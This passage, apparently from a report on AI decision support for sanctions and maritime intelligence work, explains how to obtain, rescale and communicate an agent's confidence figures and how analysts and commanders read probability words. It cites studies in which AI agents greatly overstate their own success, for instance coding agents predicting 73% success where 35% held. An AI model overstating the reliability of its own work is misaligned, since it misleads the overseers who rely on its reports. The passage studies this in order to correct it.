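Every rule for combining the analyst's judgment with the agent's judgment requires a confidence figure from the agent. An office can get this figure in five ways.

| Method | What it requires | Extra cost per case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class or token probabilities | Access to the model's internal figures | Almost none | Too high, or tied to the wording |
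| Rescaling | Past cases with known outcomes | Almost none | Stops working when cases change |
| Repeated answers | Permission to run the agent again | One full run per repeat | A repeated error looks certain |
| Asking the model | A line in the instructions | A few words of output | Overstated, and often nearly constant |
| Second model | Many past cases with known outcomes | One short run | Accurate only on familiar kinds of case |

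### Probabilities and rescaling

A classifier, such as a vision model that sorts ships into types, gives each class a score called a logit. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. A language model does the same for every token it could write next. To get the agent's confidence in a verdict, a developer makes it choose between "prohibited" and "legal" and reads the probability of the word it picks. The model computes these probabilities anyway, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that suppliers of commercial models often withhold them.

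When the agent answers in free text, the method can understate confidence because the probability of a single verdict is split between different wordings, such as "embargoed oil" and "sanctioned crude". It can also overstate confidence. If the agent has already written three paragraphs arguing that the cargo is prohibited, the word "prohibited" is almost certain to follow, however weak the argument is.

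Rescaling corrects such figures using held-out cases, which have known outcomes and which the developer did not use for training. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, *T*, before the formula turns them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a *T* below 1 raises it. The developer tries different values of *T* on the held-out cases and keeps the one that gives the actual outcomes the highest probability.

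With two possible verdicts, dividing the logits by *T* is the same as taking the *T*-th root of the odds. If the agent reports 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, but only about 81% of such verdicts prove correct, setting *T* = 2 changes the odds to √19, or about 4.4 to 1, which is 81%. The same setting turns 99% into 91%, 80% into 67% and 60% into 55%. The developer should check these figures against the record too, because a single value of *T* cannot correct every pattern of error.

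When there are two possible verdicts, temperature scaling keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so it can improve calibration but not metacognitive sensitivity. It also never lowers confidence in the chosen verdict below 50%, so it cannot correct the confidence of Agent B from the earlier example, which reports 90% on ships it always gets wrong. Platt scaling can correct it, because it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one number and adds another.

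An experiment with coding agents shows the limits of rescaling. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex to judge finished software repairs by an agent built on the same model. On average, it gave the repairs a 73% chance of working, but only 35% did. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, although a figure that low is convincing only if it was measured on tasks not used to fit the scaling. The AUC was just 0.58, so while the rescaled estimates would show a manager that about a third of the repairs work, they must have separated good repairs from bad ones very poorly.

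### Repeating the question

A developer can also run the agent on the same case 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, then group the answers that mean the same thing and count them. If 17 of the 20 answers are "prohibited", the confidence estimate is 85%. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it takes 20 times as much computation. If one run takes 15 minutes, 20 in a row take five hours.

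The method measures consistency, which can be high when accuracy is low. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, define consistency for a question with *M* options as

1 − *H* / log *M*

where *H* is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely they are spread. A model that picks one of four options 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has a consistency of 0.88. If the favoured option is correct, the model is right 97% of the time. If it is one of the wrong options, the model is right 1% of the time, and its consistency is still 0.88.

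If the agent relies on a forged port record in all 20 runs, it will probably reach the same wrong verdict in all of them. The office would learn more by withholding the port records from half the runs. If the verdict changes in those runs, the original verdict depends on a single source, which someone should check.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the agent for a percentage along with its verdict. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this percentage is just more generated text, because a model learns how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do. That explains why the percentage can be wrong, but it can still be useful, since some models' stated confidence tracks their accuracy fairly well.

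Models are known to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own and when it appeared as a user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer appeared as the user's but as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's. Presenting the agent's verdict to it as somebody else's might therefore help, but is unlikely to be enough, because the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were also overconfident about other models' repairs.

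The wording of the request also matters. When the researchers told the coding agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence about equally for good and bad repairs, which rescaling the estimates could have done more cheaply. For Claude Opus 4.5, it lowered confidence more for bad repairs, raising the AUC from 0.55 to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

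### Training a second model to predict errors

A second model can estimate how likely the agent is to be wrong. The developer runs the agent on past cases, marks each verdict right or wrong, and trains the second model to predict the mark from features of the case or from the agent's internal activity. Marking the verdicts is the main expense. If the agent is right 95% of the time, 1,000 marked cases give the second model only 50 errors to learn from.

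Yax and colleagues trained modified copies of ten small language models to predict how likely the originals were to answer factual questions correctly. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence in words. Part of that gain may come from having the trained copies give their estimates through an added component instead of in words.

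The copies' estimates reflected different things depending on the subject. On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, the estimates of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed its accuracy almost perfectly. On medical topics absent from training, they followed its consistency more closely than its accuracy, and they were far too high when the model reliably chose the same wrong answer, which is when an office most needs a warning.

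Schulze and colleagues' decision-support system, Cognitive Shadow, learns from experts' past decisions and recommends a decision for each new case. For maritime threat assessment, they plan to add a second model that looks for patterns in the first one's errors and scores, from 0 to 1, how likely a recommendation is to be right in the given situation. The abstract reads as if people had already worked with the system, but the paper reports only a baseline without AI support. A separate study of the second model was still under review.

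In the baseline, participants classified 30 simulated vessels in each 12-minute scenario. Each vessel had seven features, such as whether its identification transponder was switched on. A vessel with up to two suspicious features was "friendly", one with three or four was "uncertain", and one with five or more was "suspect". The features changed during the scenario, so participants had to keep checking. The analysis covers 35 people, nearly 90% of them students, who each completed one training scenario and three others.

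Participants classified 80.8% of the vessels correctly and tended to choose the less threatening category when they were wrong. They identified only 60% to 75% of the suspect vessels, depending on the scenario, but at least 90% of the vessels they called suspect were. They rated their confidence in their own performance at an average of 74 out of 100. They were somewhat overconfident on true-or-false questions about what had happened in the scenario, so the same people's confidence can be off by different amounts on different parts of one job.

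These results show that the task leaves room for improvement, but they do not show whether the second model works. The task is also easier to score than real threat assessment, because a simple counting rule determines the right answer. An office without such a rule might have to train the system on experts' decisions alone. The first model could then copy the experts' tendency to miss threats, and the second would predict whether an expert would agree with the recommendation rather than whether it is right. Participants will receive the system's recommendations in the next phase, and will also see its confidence in the phase after that.

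### How well current models know when they are wrong

The best language models now give useful confidence figures on short questions. In the *ConfidenceBench* study, 15 models answered 200 unpublished four-option questions and gave a percentage confidence for each answer. Guessing at random and always reporting 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. It would have scored 0.143 if it had reported 82.7% for every answer, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

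Five of the 15 models scored worse than blind guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newest models. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, which matters to an office considering a cheap model for a large volume of cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap on 108 medical questions, with an AUC of 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. But in the same test, GPT-4.1 nano had a higher AUC than the larger and more accurate GPT-4.1 mini.

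An agent's confidence figures can also be informative on average but useless in a particular subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models, describes one with an AUC of 0.712 overall and 0.889 on applied subjects, but 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than chance. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the even narrower task of guessing which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers.

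Confident errors are also common when models have to search for evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and found that they stated confidence above 80% in 120 of their 167 wrong answers, or 72%. That figure is a share of wrong answers, not of confident answers, and most right answers may have come with high confidence too. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining.

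Training can make a model's stated confidence match its behaviour more closely. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, a June paper from Yale University and Google Research, used a method with four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question and attaches a confidence figure to each sentence.
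2. Software compares sampled answers to estimate how consistently the model makes each claim, and checks whether the stated figure is close to that estimate.
3. The model predicts what share of its figures will pass the check.
4. Training reinforces the answers whose figures match best, and does so more strongly when the prediction in step 3 was accurate.

The last step multiplies the reinforcement for a well-matched answer by 2 − (*predicted share* − *actual share*)². If 80% of the figures pass, the multiplier is 1.99 when the model predicted 90% and 1.64 when it predicted 20%.

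On a 0-to-1 scale of how well stated confidence matches consistency, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with instructions designed to help them. The paper's headline gain of "up to 63%" is the new method's improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B; on Llama, the improvement was about 9%.

Liu and colleagues call this kind of match faithful calibration and distinguish it from agreement with the facts. A model that always repeated the same false claim with 99% confidence would score very well on their scale. After training, Llama was still wrong on 59% of questions, and its Brier score was worse than after ordinary reinforcement learning (0.26 against 0.20). Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence matched its consistency less well, but its Brier score was better, at 0.15. An office that used a model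 trained this way would still have to rescale the model's confidence figures against known outcomes.

### From one answer to a task of many steps

Most of these results concern single answers, whereas a bespoke agent works in steps. Suppose it checks a ship in ten steps, such as finding the registration, tracing the owner and matching position reports to port calls, and its verdict is right only if every step is right. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the verdict to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

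Real errors are rarely independent. The agent would be right on 95% of ships if the ten steps always failed together, but on only 50% if no two ever failed on the same ship. Each step's 95% would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so good calibration at every step doesn't establish how often the whole task succeeds. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and find that step errors in real agent runs are linked. Agents can also recover from mistakes. If the agent caught and corrected half its errors, each step would be right 97.5% of the time, and the whole-task estimate that assumes independent errors would rise to 78%.

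Developers sometimes summarize an agent's confidence in a run by taking the last step's confidence, the average across steps or the minimum. These can differ widely. If an early step has 50% confidence and the other nine have 99%, the last step's confidence is 99%, the average is 94% and the minimum is 50%, while multiplying all ten gives 46%. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared the last-step, average and minimum summaries for one common agent design. The minimum gave the lowest calibration error, but that was still 0.255.

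*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes a better target: the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. An agent can often reach a correct result by several routes, so it may be unclear whether an individual step was "right", but the final result can be checked.

In studies so far, agents have estimated this probability badly. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro predicted success on 77% of its coding tasks and succeeded on 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. On 97% of tasks, Claude lowered its estimate while working, but by about as much when it succeeded as when it failed. Lin and colleagues found that, over runs of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

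Newer models have the same problem on very hard tasks, though their estimates still contain some information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Across the 87 problems that remained after an audit, it gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and settled nine, or 10.3%. It settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. The estimates were useful for choosing where to start but far too high to take literally. Because the model picked its own problems and discarded those below 50%, the study can't show how it would rate a caseload assigned by someone else.

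A second model can also estimate how likely a whole run is to succeed. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains such a model on the token probabilities from every step. It identifies scarce data as a problem, because each completed run, however long and expensive, provides only one success or failure to learn from.

### When the cases change

All these estimates depend on the cases used to produce them. Suppose that on the office's usual shipping routes, 87% of the agent's verdicts were correct when it reported 87% confidence. Smugglers then start copying the transponder identities of legal ships. For these disguised ships, only 55% of the verdicts reported at 87% confidence are correct, which is little better than chance, but the screen still shows 87%. If a quarter of the ships are disguised, the overall share of correct verdicts falls only to 79%, a modest decline that hides how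 unreliable the agent is on disguised ships.

A standard classifier can't warn of this because it has to divide 100% probability among the classes it was trained on, even when the object belongs to none of them. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, such as a blurred picture that could show either of two familiar vehicles. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data. If an enemy repaints its vehicles in a new camouflage pattern, the system should report high epistemic uncertainty, and the analyst would know to disregard its classification.

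Tomsett and colleagues expect such shifts to be normal in military coalitions. Developers train systems on data from earlier operations, but the enemy changes its behaviour and may tamper with the data, and nobody has time to label enough new examples. Analysts may also have to use an ally's system that they have never seen. Tomsett and colleagues argue from an invented example, not an experiment, but the results of Yax and colleagues fit their argument. The further a question was from the training questions, the more the estimates reflected consistency instead of accuracy. Consistency was the less precise signal but the one that carried over to new subjects, so it may be worth running the agent several times on unfamiliar cases.

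An office can measure how unusual a case is by comparing it with the most similar cases in its records. If it finds nothing close, it should treat the agent's percentage as untested. This check would probably catch the new camouflage but not a good forgery, since a forger tries to make the record look like thousands of legal ones.

### Plans and enemy intentions

Some of the agent's outputs may never have a known outcome. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that measures of reliability suit systems that identify vehicles, because someone can check the vehicle and retrain the system. They are least helpful for plans and for assessments of what an enemy intends. Nobody can know beforehand whether these are right, and people may still disagree afterwards, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested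 on a false pattern in the data. Pfaff uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a correct answer, and mysteries, which don't.

He proposes judging the "fit" between the whole human-machine system and its environment, rather than reliability. In each decision cycle, staff would ask whether the system presents relevant information clearly, whether its explanations are plausible and help people act, and whether feedback improves it.

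An office can split many forecasts into smaller questions whose answers it will learn. It may never learn what an enemy commander intended, but it can learn whether bridging equipment reached the river by Friday. If the agent gives probabilities for a few hundred such events, the office can calculate the agent's calibration and Brier score. The answers are also evidence about the larger question. Suppose the office thinks an attack and a feint are equally likely, and expects to see the equipment 80% of the time before an attack and 20% of the time before a feint. If the equipment arrives, the odds of an attack become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

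The reply works better for events than for intentions. The 80% and 20% in that calculation are judgments that the office can rarely check, and an enemy planning a convincing feint would move the equipment too. If the commander reinforces the river and no attack comes, she also can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or her reinforcements deterred the enemy. The office can check a plan's fuel estimates, travel times and weapon ranges, but it never sees how the plans it rejected would have turned out.

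Pfaff is therefore right that no track record supports a percentage for a plan's overall merit. But his alternative still requires checking outcomes. Fluent agents readily produce plausible explanations, so staff who judge fit by plausibility could approve a poor system. Pfaff himself compares an adequate system to a predator that catches enough of its prey to survive, which implies a success rate that someone has to measure. An office can ask the agent for separate probabilities on the parts of a plan that events will confirm or refute, and refuse a single figure for the whole.

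## Putting people and agents on one scale of confidence

Suppose the sanctions office has checked its agent's figures against past cases and found them sound, and the agent puts the probability that the ship is carrying prohibited cargo at 70%. The commander can still end up with a different number. The agent may write "likely" instead of 70%, and the commander may take "likely" to mean 85%. An officer who shortens the report may write only that the ship "appears to be carrying prohibited cargo", which leaves out the probability. With the office's original costs, the threshold for boarding is 80%, so a commander who reads "likely" as 85% will board by mistake, because the agent's actual estimate was 70%.

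### The American and British vocabularies

Intelligence agencies had this problem long before they used AI. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled an American estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When he later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

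The usual remedy is a fixed list of terms, each with its own probability range. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the American list in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The British list, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

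| ICD 203 terms | Band | UK yardstick term | Band (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
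| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The American and British lists of probability terms are similar enough that allies may overlook the differences. An American analyst calls a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst calls it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more worrying. The British bands also have gaps between them, so an agent that computes 78% needs a rounding rule before it can choose a term. The American bands share endpoints, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely".

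That boundary is also the sanctions office's threshold for boarding, so the American terms suit its ordinary cases well. They fail when higher stakes raise the threshold. If the ship belongs to a nuclear-armed state and the threshold is 98%, "almost certain" covers both 96%, when the office should let the ship pass, and 99%, when it should board.

### Likelihood and confidence in the analysis

Both governments distinguish the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the reasoning behind that likelihood. ODNI bases confidence on the logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. According to the UK government, analysts can also use the rating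 to explain how likely a judgment is to change.

To see why an office needs both, compare two ships that each have a 70% chance of carrying prohibited cargo. For one ship, the agent has read every available record, and 70% of past ships with the same pattern turned out to be guilty. There is nothing left to check, so the office should let it pass and accept an expected loss of 0.7. For the other ship, the verdict rests on one gap in the position reports, and the port authority has not yet answered a query. The office expects the answer to raise the probability to 95% or lower it to 20%. (The chance of the higher figure must then be two in three, or the present estimate would not be 70%.)

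If the answer raises the probability to 95%, the office boards the ship, and if it lowers the probability to 20%, the office lets the ship pass. The expected loss is 0.2 in either case. Even if waiting for the answer adds 0.2, the total is 0.4 instead of 0.7. With only the likelihood, the office would treat the two ships alike, but the commander could see from a low confidence rating on the second that a phone call is worth the delay.

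The two ratings are not fully independent. An office with one weak source should rarely call anything "almost certain", because weak evidence seldom justifies a probability that high. Much of the confusion about the ratings comes from the word "confidence". Psychologists and computer scientists use it for the probability that a judgment is correct. When the judgment is that cargo is prohibited, ODNI calls that probability likelihood. If a developer labels the agent's output "Confidence: 70%", an intelligence officer may reasonably read it as a rating of the sources. The label should instead say "Probability that the cargo is prohibited".

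### One sentence and three readers

Suppose the agent has read all the records, estimates a 65% probability, and writes, "We have high confidence that the vessel is likely carrying prohibited cargo." ICD 203 forbids this sentence because it combines a confidence level with a degree of likelihood.

The analyst knows the directive, so she reads "likely" as 55–80% and "high confidence" to mean that the evidence is good. She would therefore let the ship pass without further checks, which is what the agent's estimate supports.

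The commander interprets "high confidence" as about a 90% chance that the cargo is prohibited. She boards, and the expected loss is 1.4 instead of 0.65.

The office's lawyer treats both phrases as hedges on the same claim. He thinks the agent is about 90% sure of something that is only 65% likely, so he puts the claim's likelihood near 59%. He asks for more evidence before anyone acts, although the agent has already read everything available.

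Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences would make these mistakes harder to make, as in "The vessel is likely (65%) to be carrying prohibited cargo. Our confidence in this analysis is high because the records are complete." ODNI says the rule is meant to avoid confusion, but cites no test of whether separate sentences help readers.

### How people read probability words

Official bands help only readers who know and remember them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools the probabilities that people in earlier studies gave to common expressions. On average, they took "almost certain" to mean 92%, which is below the American band and falls in a gap between two British ones. They took "very likely" to mean 85% and "highly probable" 90%, although ODNI treats the two as equivalent. "Probable" averaged 68%, near the middle of both official bands. The hedge "I'm not certain,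 but it could be" averaged 56%, so if an agent writes this about whether the ship's cargo is prohibited, readers are likely to think that it probably is.

Readers differ more than averages show. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. They also read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common. This could lead to double counting. If smuggling is frequent on the ship's route, the agent has presumably already raised its estimate to account for this, and a reader who knows the route may raise it again.

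Negative wording changes the message too. If people read these words consistently, the probabilities they give to "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100%. They add up to only 85% in the human data that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses as a benchmark. A reader who takes "likely" as 70% would therefore take "unlikely" as about 15%. If the agent writes that the cargo is "likely prohibited", this reader sees a 70% chance that it is prohibited. If an editor changes this to "unlikely to be legal", the reader sees a chance of about 85%, which moves the ship across the boarding threshold.

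### How language models read them

The agent also has to interpret the analyst's words. Petridis and colleagues gave 11 expressions to 19 models from six companies and asked each model to assign each expression a number from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and mostly gave similar but somewhat higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The models were more consistent than people about opposites, with values for "likely" and "unlikely" that added up to about 96.

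The researchers then tested whether each model converted consistently between numbers and words. They gave it a number and asked for a matching word or phrase, then asked in a separate query what number that phrase meant. The leading models usually gave a number close to the original, but a few models did no better than chance. An office should run this test on its own agent, because it takes only a few hundred short queries and a model that fails it cannot be trusted to translate figures into words. When the researchers also asked for an explanation, each model's answers varied less, but the models differed more from one another. Offices with different suppliers should therefore not assume that their agents mean the same thing by "likely".

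When these words are part of a claim rather than on their own, the models' tendency to mix a speaker's belief with their own becomes a problem. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when they believed the statement it
 qualified. Suppose the agent has concluded that the cargo is prohibited and the analyst types that it is "probably legal". The agent will tend to read her "probably" as weaker than she meant it, and so discount her doubt when the two disagree, which is why she should type a number instead.

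### What users think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model's answers convey its internal confidence to readers. Each of 301 participants judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. They saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which participants never saw.

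| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence in its answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People who read the ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

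A further experiment varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People's confidence followed the wording closely, so they did pay attention to doubt when the model expressed it. But their confidence also rose with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" about nine. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, so the extra text made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

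Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as those where a participant had seen "I am not sure" and the model's internal confidence was low. People's confidence in these answers was better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because this analysis selected from existing data, it does not show that a live system would have the same effect, but it is good evidence that plain wording can convey much of the lost information.

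Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model. An analyst with satellite pictures might gain more, because she can consult them when the agent is unsure. The size of the gap may not be the same for a current agent, because the models are several generations old and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

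### What people assume when the agent gives no figure

People form a view of an agent's confidence even if it doesn't express any. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments, each with 52 to 113 participants. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers generated the person's and the robot's choices and response times in the same way, so the two performed identically. Participants gave the robot an average rating of 54 and the person 46.

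The difference remained when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and showed no picture of it. It was smaller on general-knowledge questions (63 against 59), and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. The difference shrank as participants saw more of the agents' choices, but did not disappear. In another experiment, participants who received advice changed their own answers more often when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

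Beliefs about accuracy explain at least part of this. In the last experiment, participants watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another 54%. The researchers then made both 65% accurate, and participants still rated the first as more confident (59 against 55). An agent's reputation from last year's cases could similarly affect how confident the analyst thinks it is today, even after the cases have changed.

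Participants also rated faster choices as more confident, and speed affected their ratings more when they were watching the robot. For a bespoke agent, speed may be misleading, since an agent that answers quickly may have searched fewer records. After a run of high ratings, participants also tended to rate the next choice high. An analyst who has rated several verdicts in a queue high might therefore rate the next one higher than if it had come first.

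The agents in these experiments never stated how confident they were, so the results don't show how much a stated figure would correct the impression. They do suggest that leaving the figure out affects that impression, at least on tasks where people expect machines to be good. Colombatto and Fleming suggest telling users the system's overall accuracy. That would help with the general impression, but the analyst still wouldn't know which verdicts to doubt.

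### When partners sound alike

People who work together usually solve part of this problem without being told to. *Coming to Terms* (Fusaroli and colleagues, 2012) is the source of the earlier finding that pairs gained from a shared vocabulary for confidence. Partners in that study also picked up each other's language more generally, but this did not improve their decisions. This suggests that an agent will not improve the team merely by imitating the analyst's style.

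Even a shared vocabulary for confidence can mislead. *Confidence matching in group decision-making* (Bang, Aitchison and colleagues, 2017) found that partners adjust their stated confidence until each expresses certainty, and doubt, about as often as the other. This works well if they are equally skilled, because the same rating then means roughly the same thing from either partner. But partners also match when one is much better than the other, and the ratings then no longer show who is more likely to be right.

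Suppose the analyst and the agent have matched in this way. Each says "very likely" about half of the ships and "likely" about the other half, but their records differ:

| Stated confidence | Analyst's verdicts that prove correct | Agent's verdicts that prove correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" | 95% | 75% |
| "Likely" | 85% | 60% |

The agent now says that a ship is "very likely" carrying prohibited cargo, and the analyst says that it is "likely" legal. A commander who follows the stronger word sides with the agent. Combining the two members' odds as before, under the same assumptions, gives about 1.9 to 1 that the ship is legal, so the commander will be wrong about two times in three. The two members share a vocabulary and use each word equally often, but they do not have aligned expression because the same words stand for different chances of being right.

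Matching a partner's confidence could be more harmful with an agent than with a colleague. Colombatto and Fleming point out that people usually do this using cues such as tone of voice, which software mostly lacks, so with an agent they may match the confidence they assume it has. An analyst who assumes the agent is very sure might start to overstate her own confidence to match. If she writes down her confidence figure before she sees the agent's, the office at least has a record of what she thought.

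Telling an agent to use the ICD 203 terms has the same limitation as copying a partner's words. The office still has to check past cases and count how often the agent was right when it used each term. If the agent wrote "very likely" about 50 ships and was right about 34 of them, its "very likely" means about 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 79%. That interval is almost entirely within the band for "likely", so the office should change the term to "likely".

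It is better to take the choice of words away from the model. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that maps the model's confidence to a set phrase, using a meta-analysis of how people read 35 common expressions, and puts the phrase either in the sentence or after it. An office can do the same with figures it has already rescaled, but it must still decide whose reading of the phrases to follow. For a probability of 92%, the pooled readings of ordinary people suggest "almost certain", while ICD 203 requires "very likely". An office that writes for trained analysts should use the official term, and one whose reports also reach ministers or the press should print the number beside it.

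### Choosing a format

| Format | Example | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 70% | Readers can compare it with a threshold, and the office can score it later | It may look more exact than it is |
| Word with band | Likely (55–80%) | Staff know it, and it makes no claim to precision | The band may be too wide for the decision |
| Range | 60–80% | It shows that the estimate could move | Readers have to guess what the ends mean |
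| Evidence for and against | Gap in position reports; pictures of grain at the dock | Readers can add what they know and notice a shared source | It gives no probability, and length can pass for confidence |

The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. This objection is fair when an analyst has made up a number because a form required one, but it is weaker when an agent's 70% comes from several hundred past ships with known outcomes. Replacing that figure with a word discards information the commander needs whenever her threshold falls inside the word's band.

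A range such as "60–80%" is ambiguous, though it seems more honest than a single number. It might describe the spread of the agent's repeated answers, the statistical uncertainty in its record, or how far new evidence could move the estimate. It also doesn't help the commander decide whether to board now. Expected loss is linear in probability, so if 60% and 80% are equally plausible, she should act as she would at 70%. The range matters only for deciding whether to check first, and a sentence on what could change the estimate is more useful for that.

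A list of evidence is the only format that lets the analyst notice that she and the agent relied on the same port record. The results of Steyvers and colleagues give reason to avoid long explanations, but their participants mostly had no independent knowledge to compare with the text. An expert would probably find two or three lines of checkable facts more useful than a paragraph of reasoning.

None of these experiments had officials use all four formats for comparison, so the choice rests partly on argument. The strongest combination is a number with the official term and band in brackets, followed by a short list of evidence. If someone drops the number or the term when copying the sentence, the other is still there.

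### What must travel with a confidence statement

The false report on the Chinese ship reached the officers planning the boarding without any sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Existing standards would have supplied part of what was missing. ODNI requires analysts to describe their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and explain changes in their judgments. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, adds that a judgment should contain a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe, so that events can prove it wrong. Neither document deals with an agent's track record. When someone copies an agent's confidence statement into a report, these items should go with it:

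1. The claim and the period it covers.
2. The probability as a number, with the term, its band and the name of the official list.
3. Who made the estimate: the agent (with its version), the analyst, or both. If both, the two original figures, and whether the analyst gave hers before seeing the agent's.
4. The record behind the number, i.e., how many similar cases the office has checked and how often the verdict was right at about this figure. If there is no such record, the statement should say so.
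5. Confidence in the analysis, in a separate sentence, with the reason for it.
6. The main sources for and against, and whether any of them depend on each other.
7. The assumption that matters most, and what the probability would be without it.
8. What new information would change the estimate, and by how much.
9. The time of the estimate, and any change since the previous one.

For the ship with the unanswered query, the statement might read:

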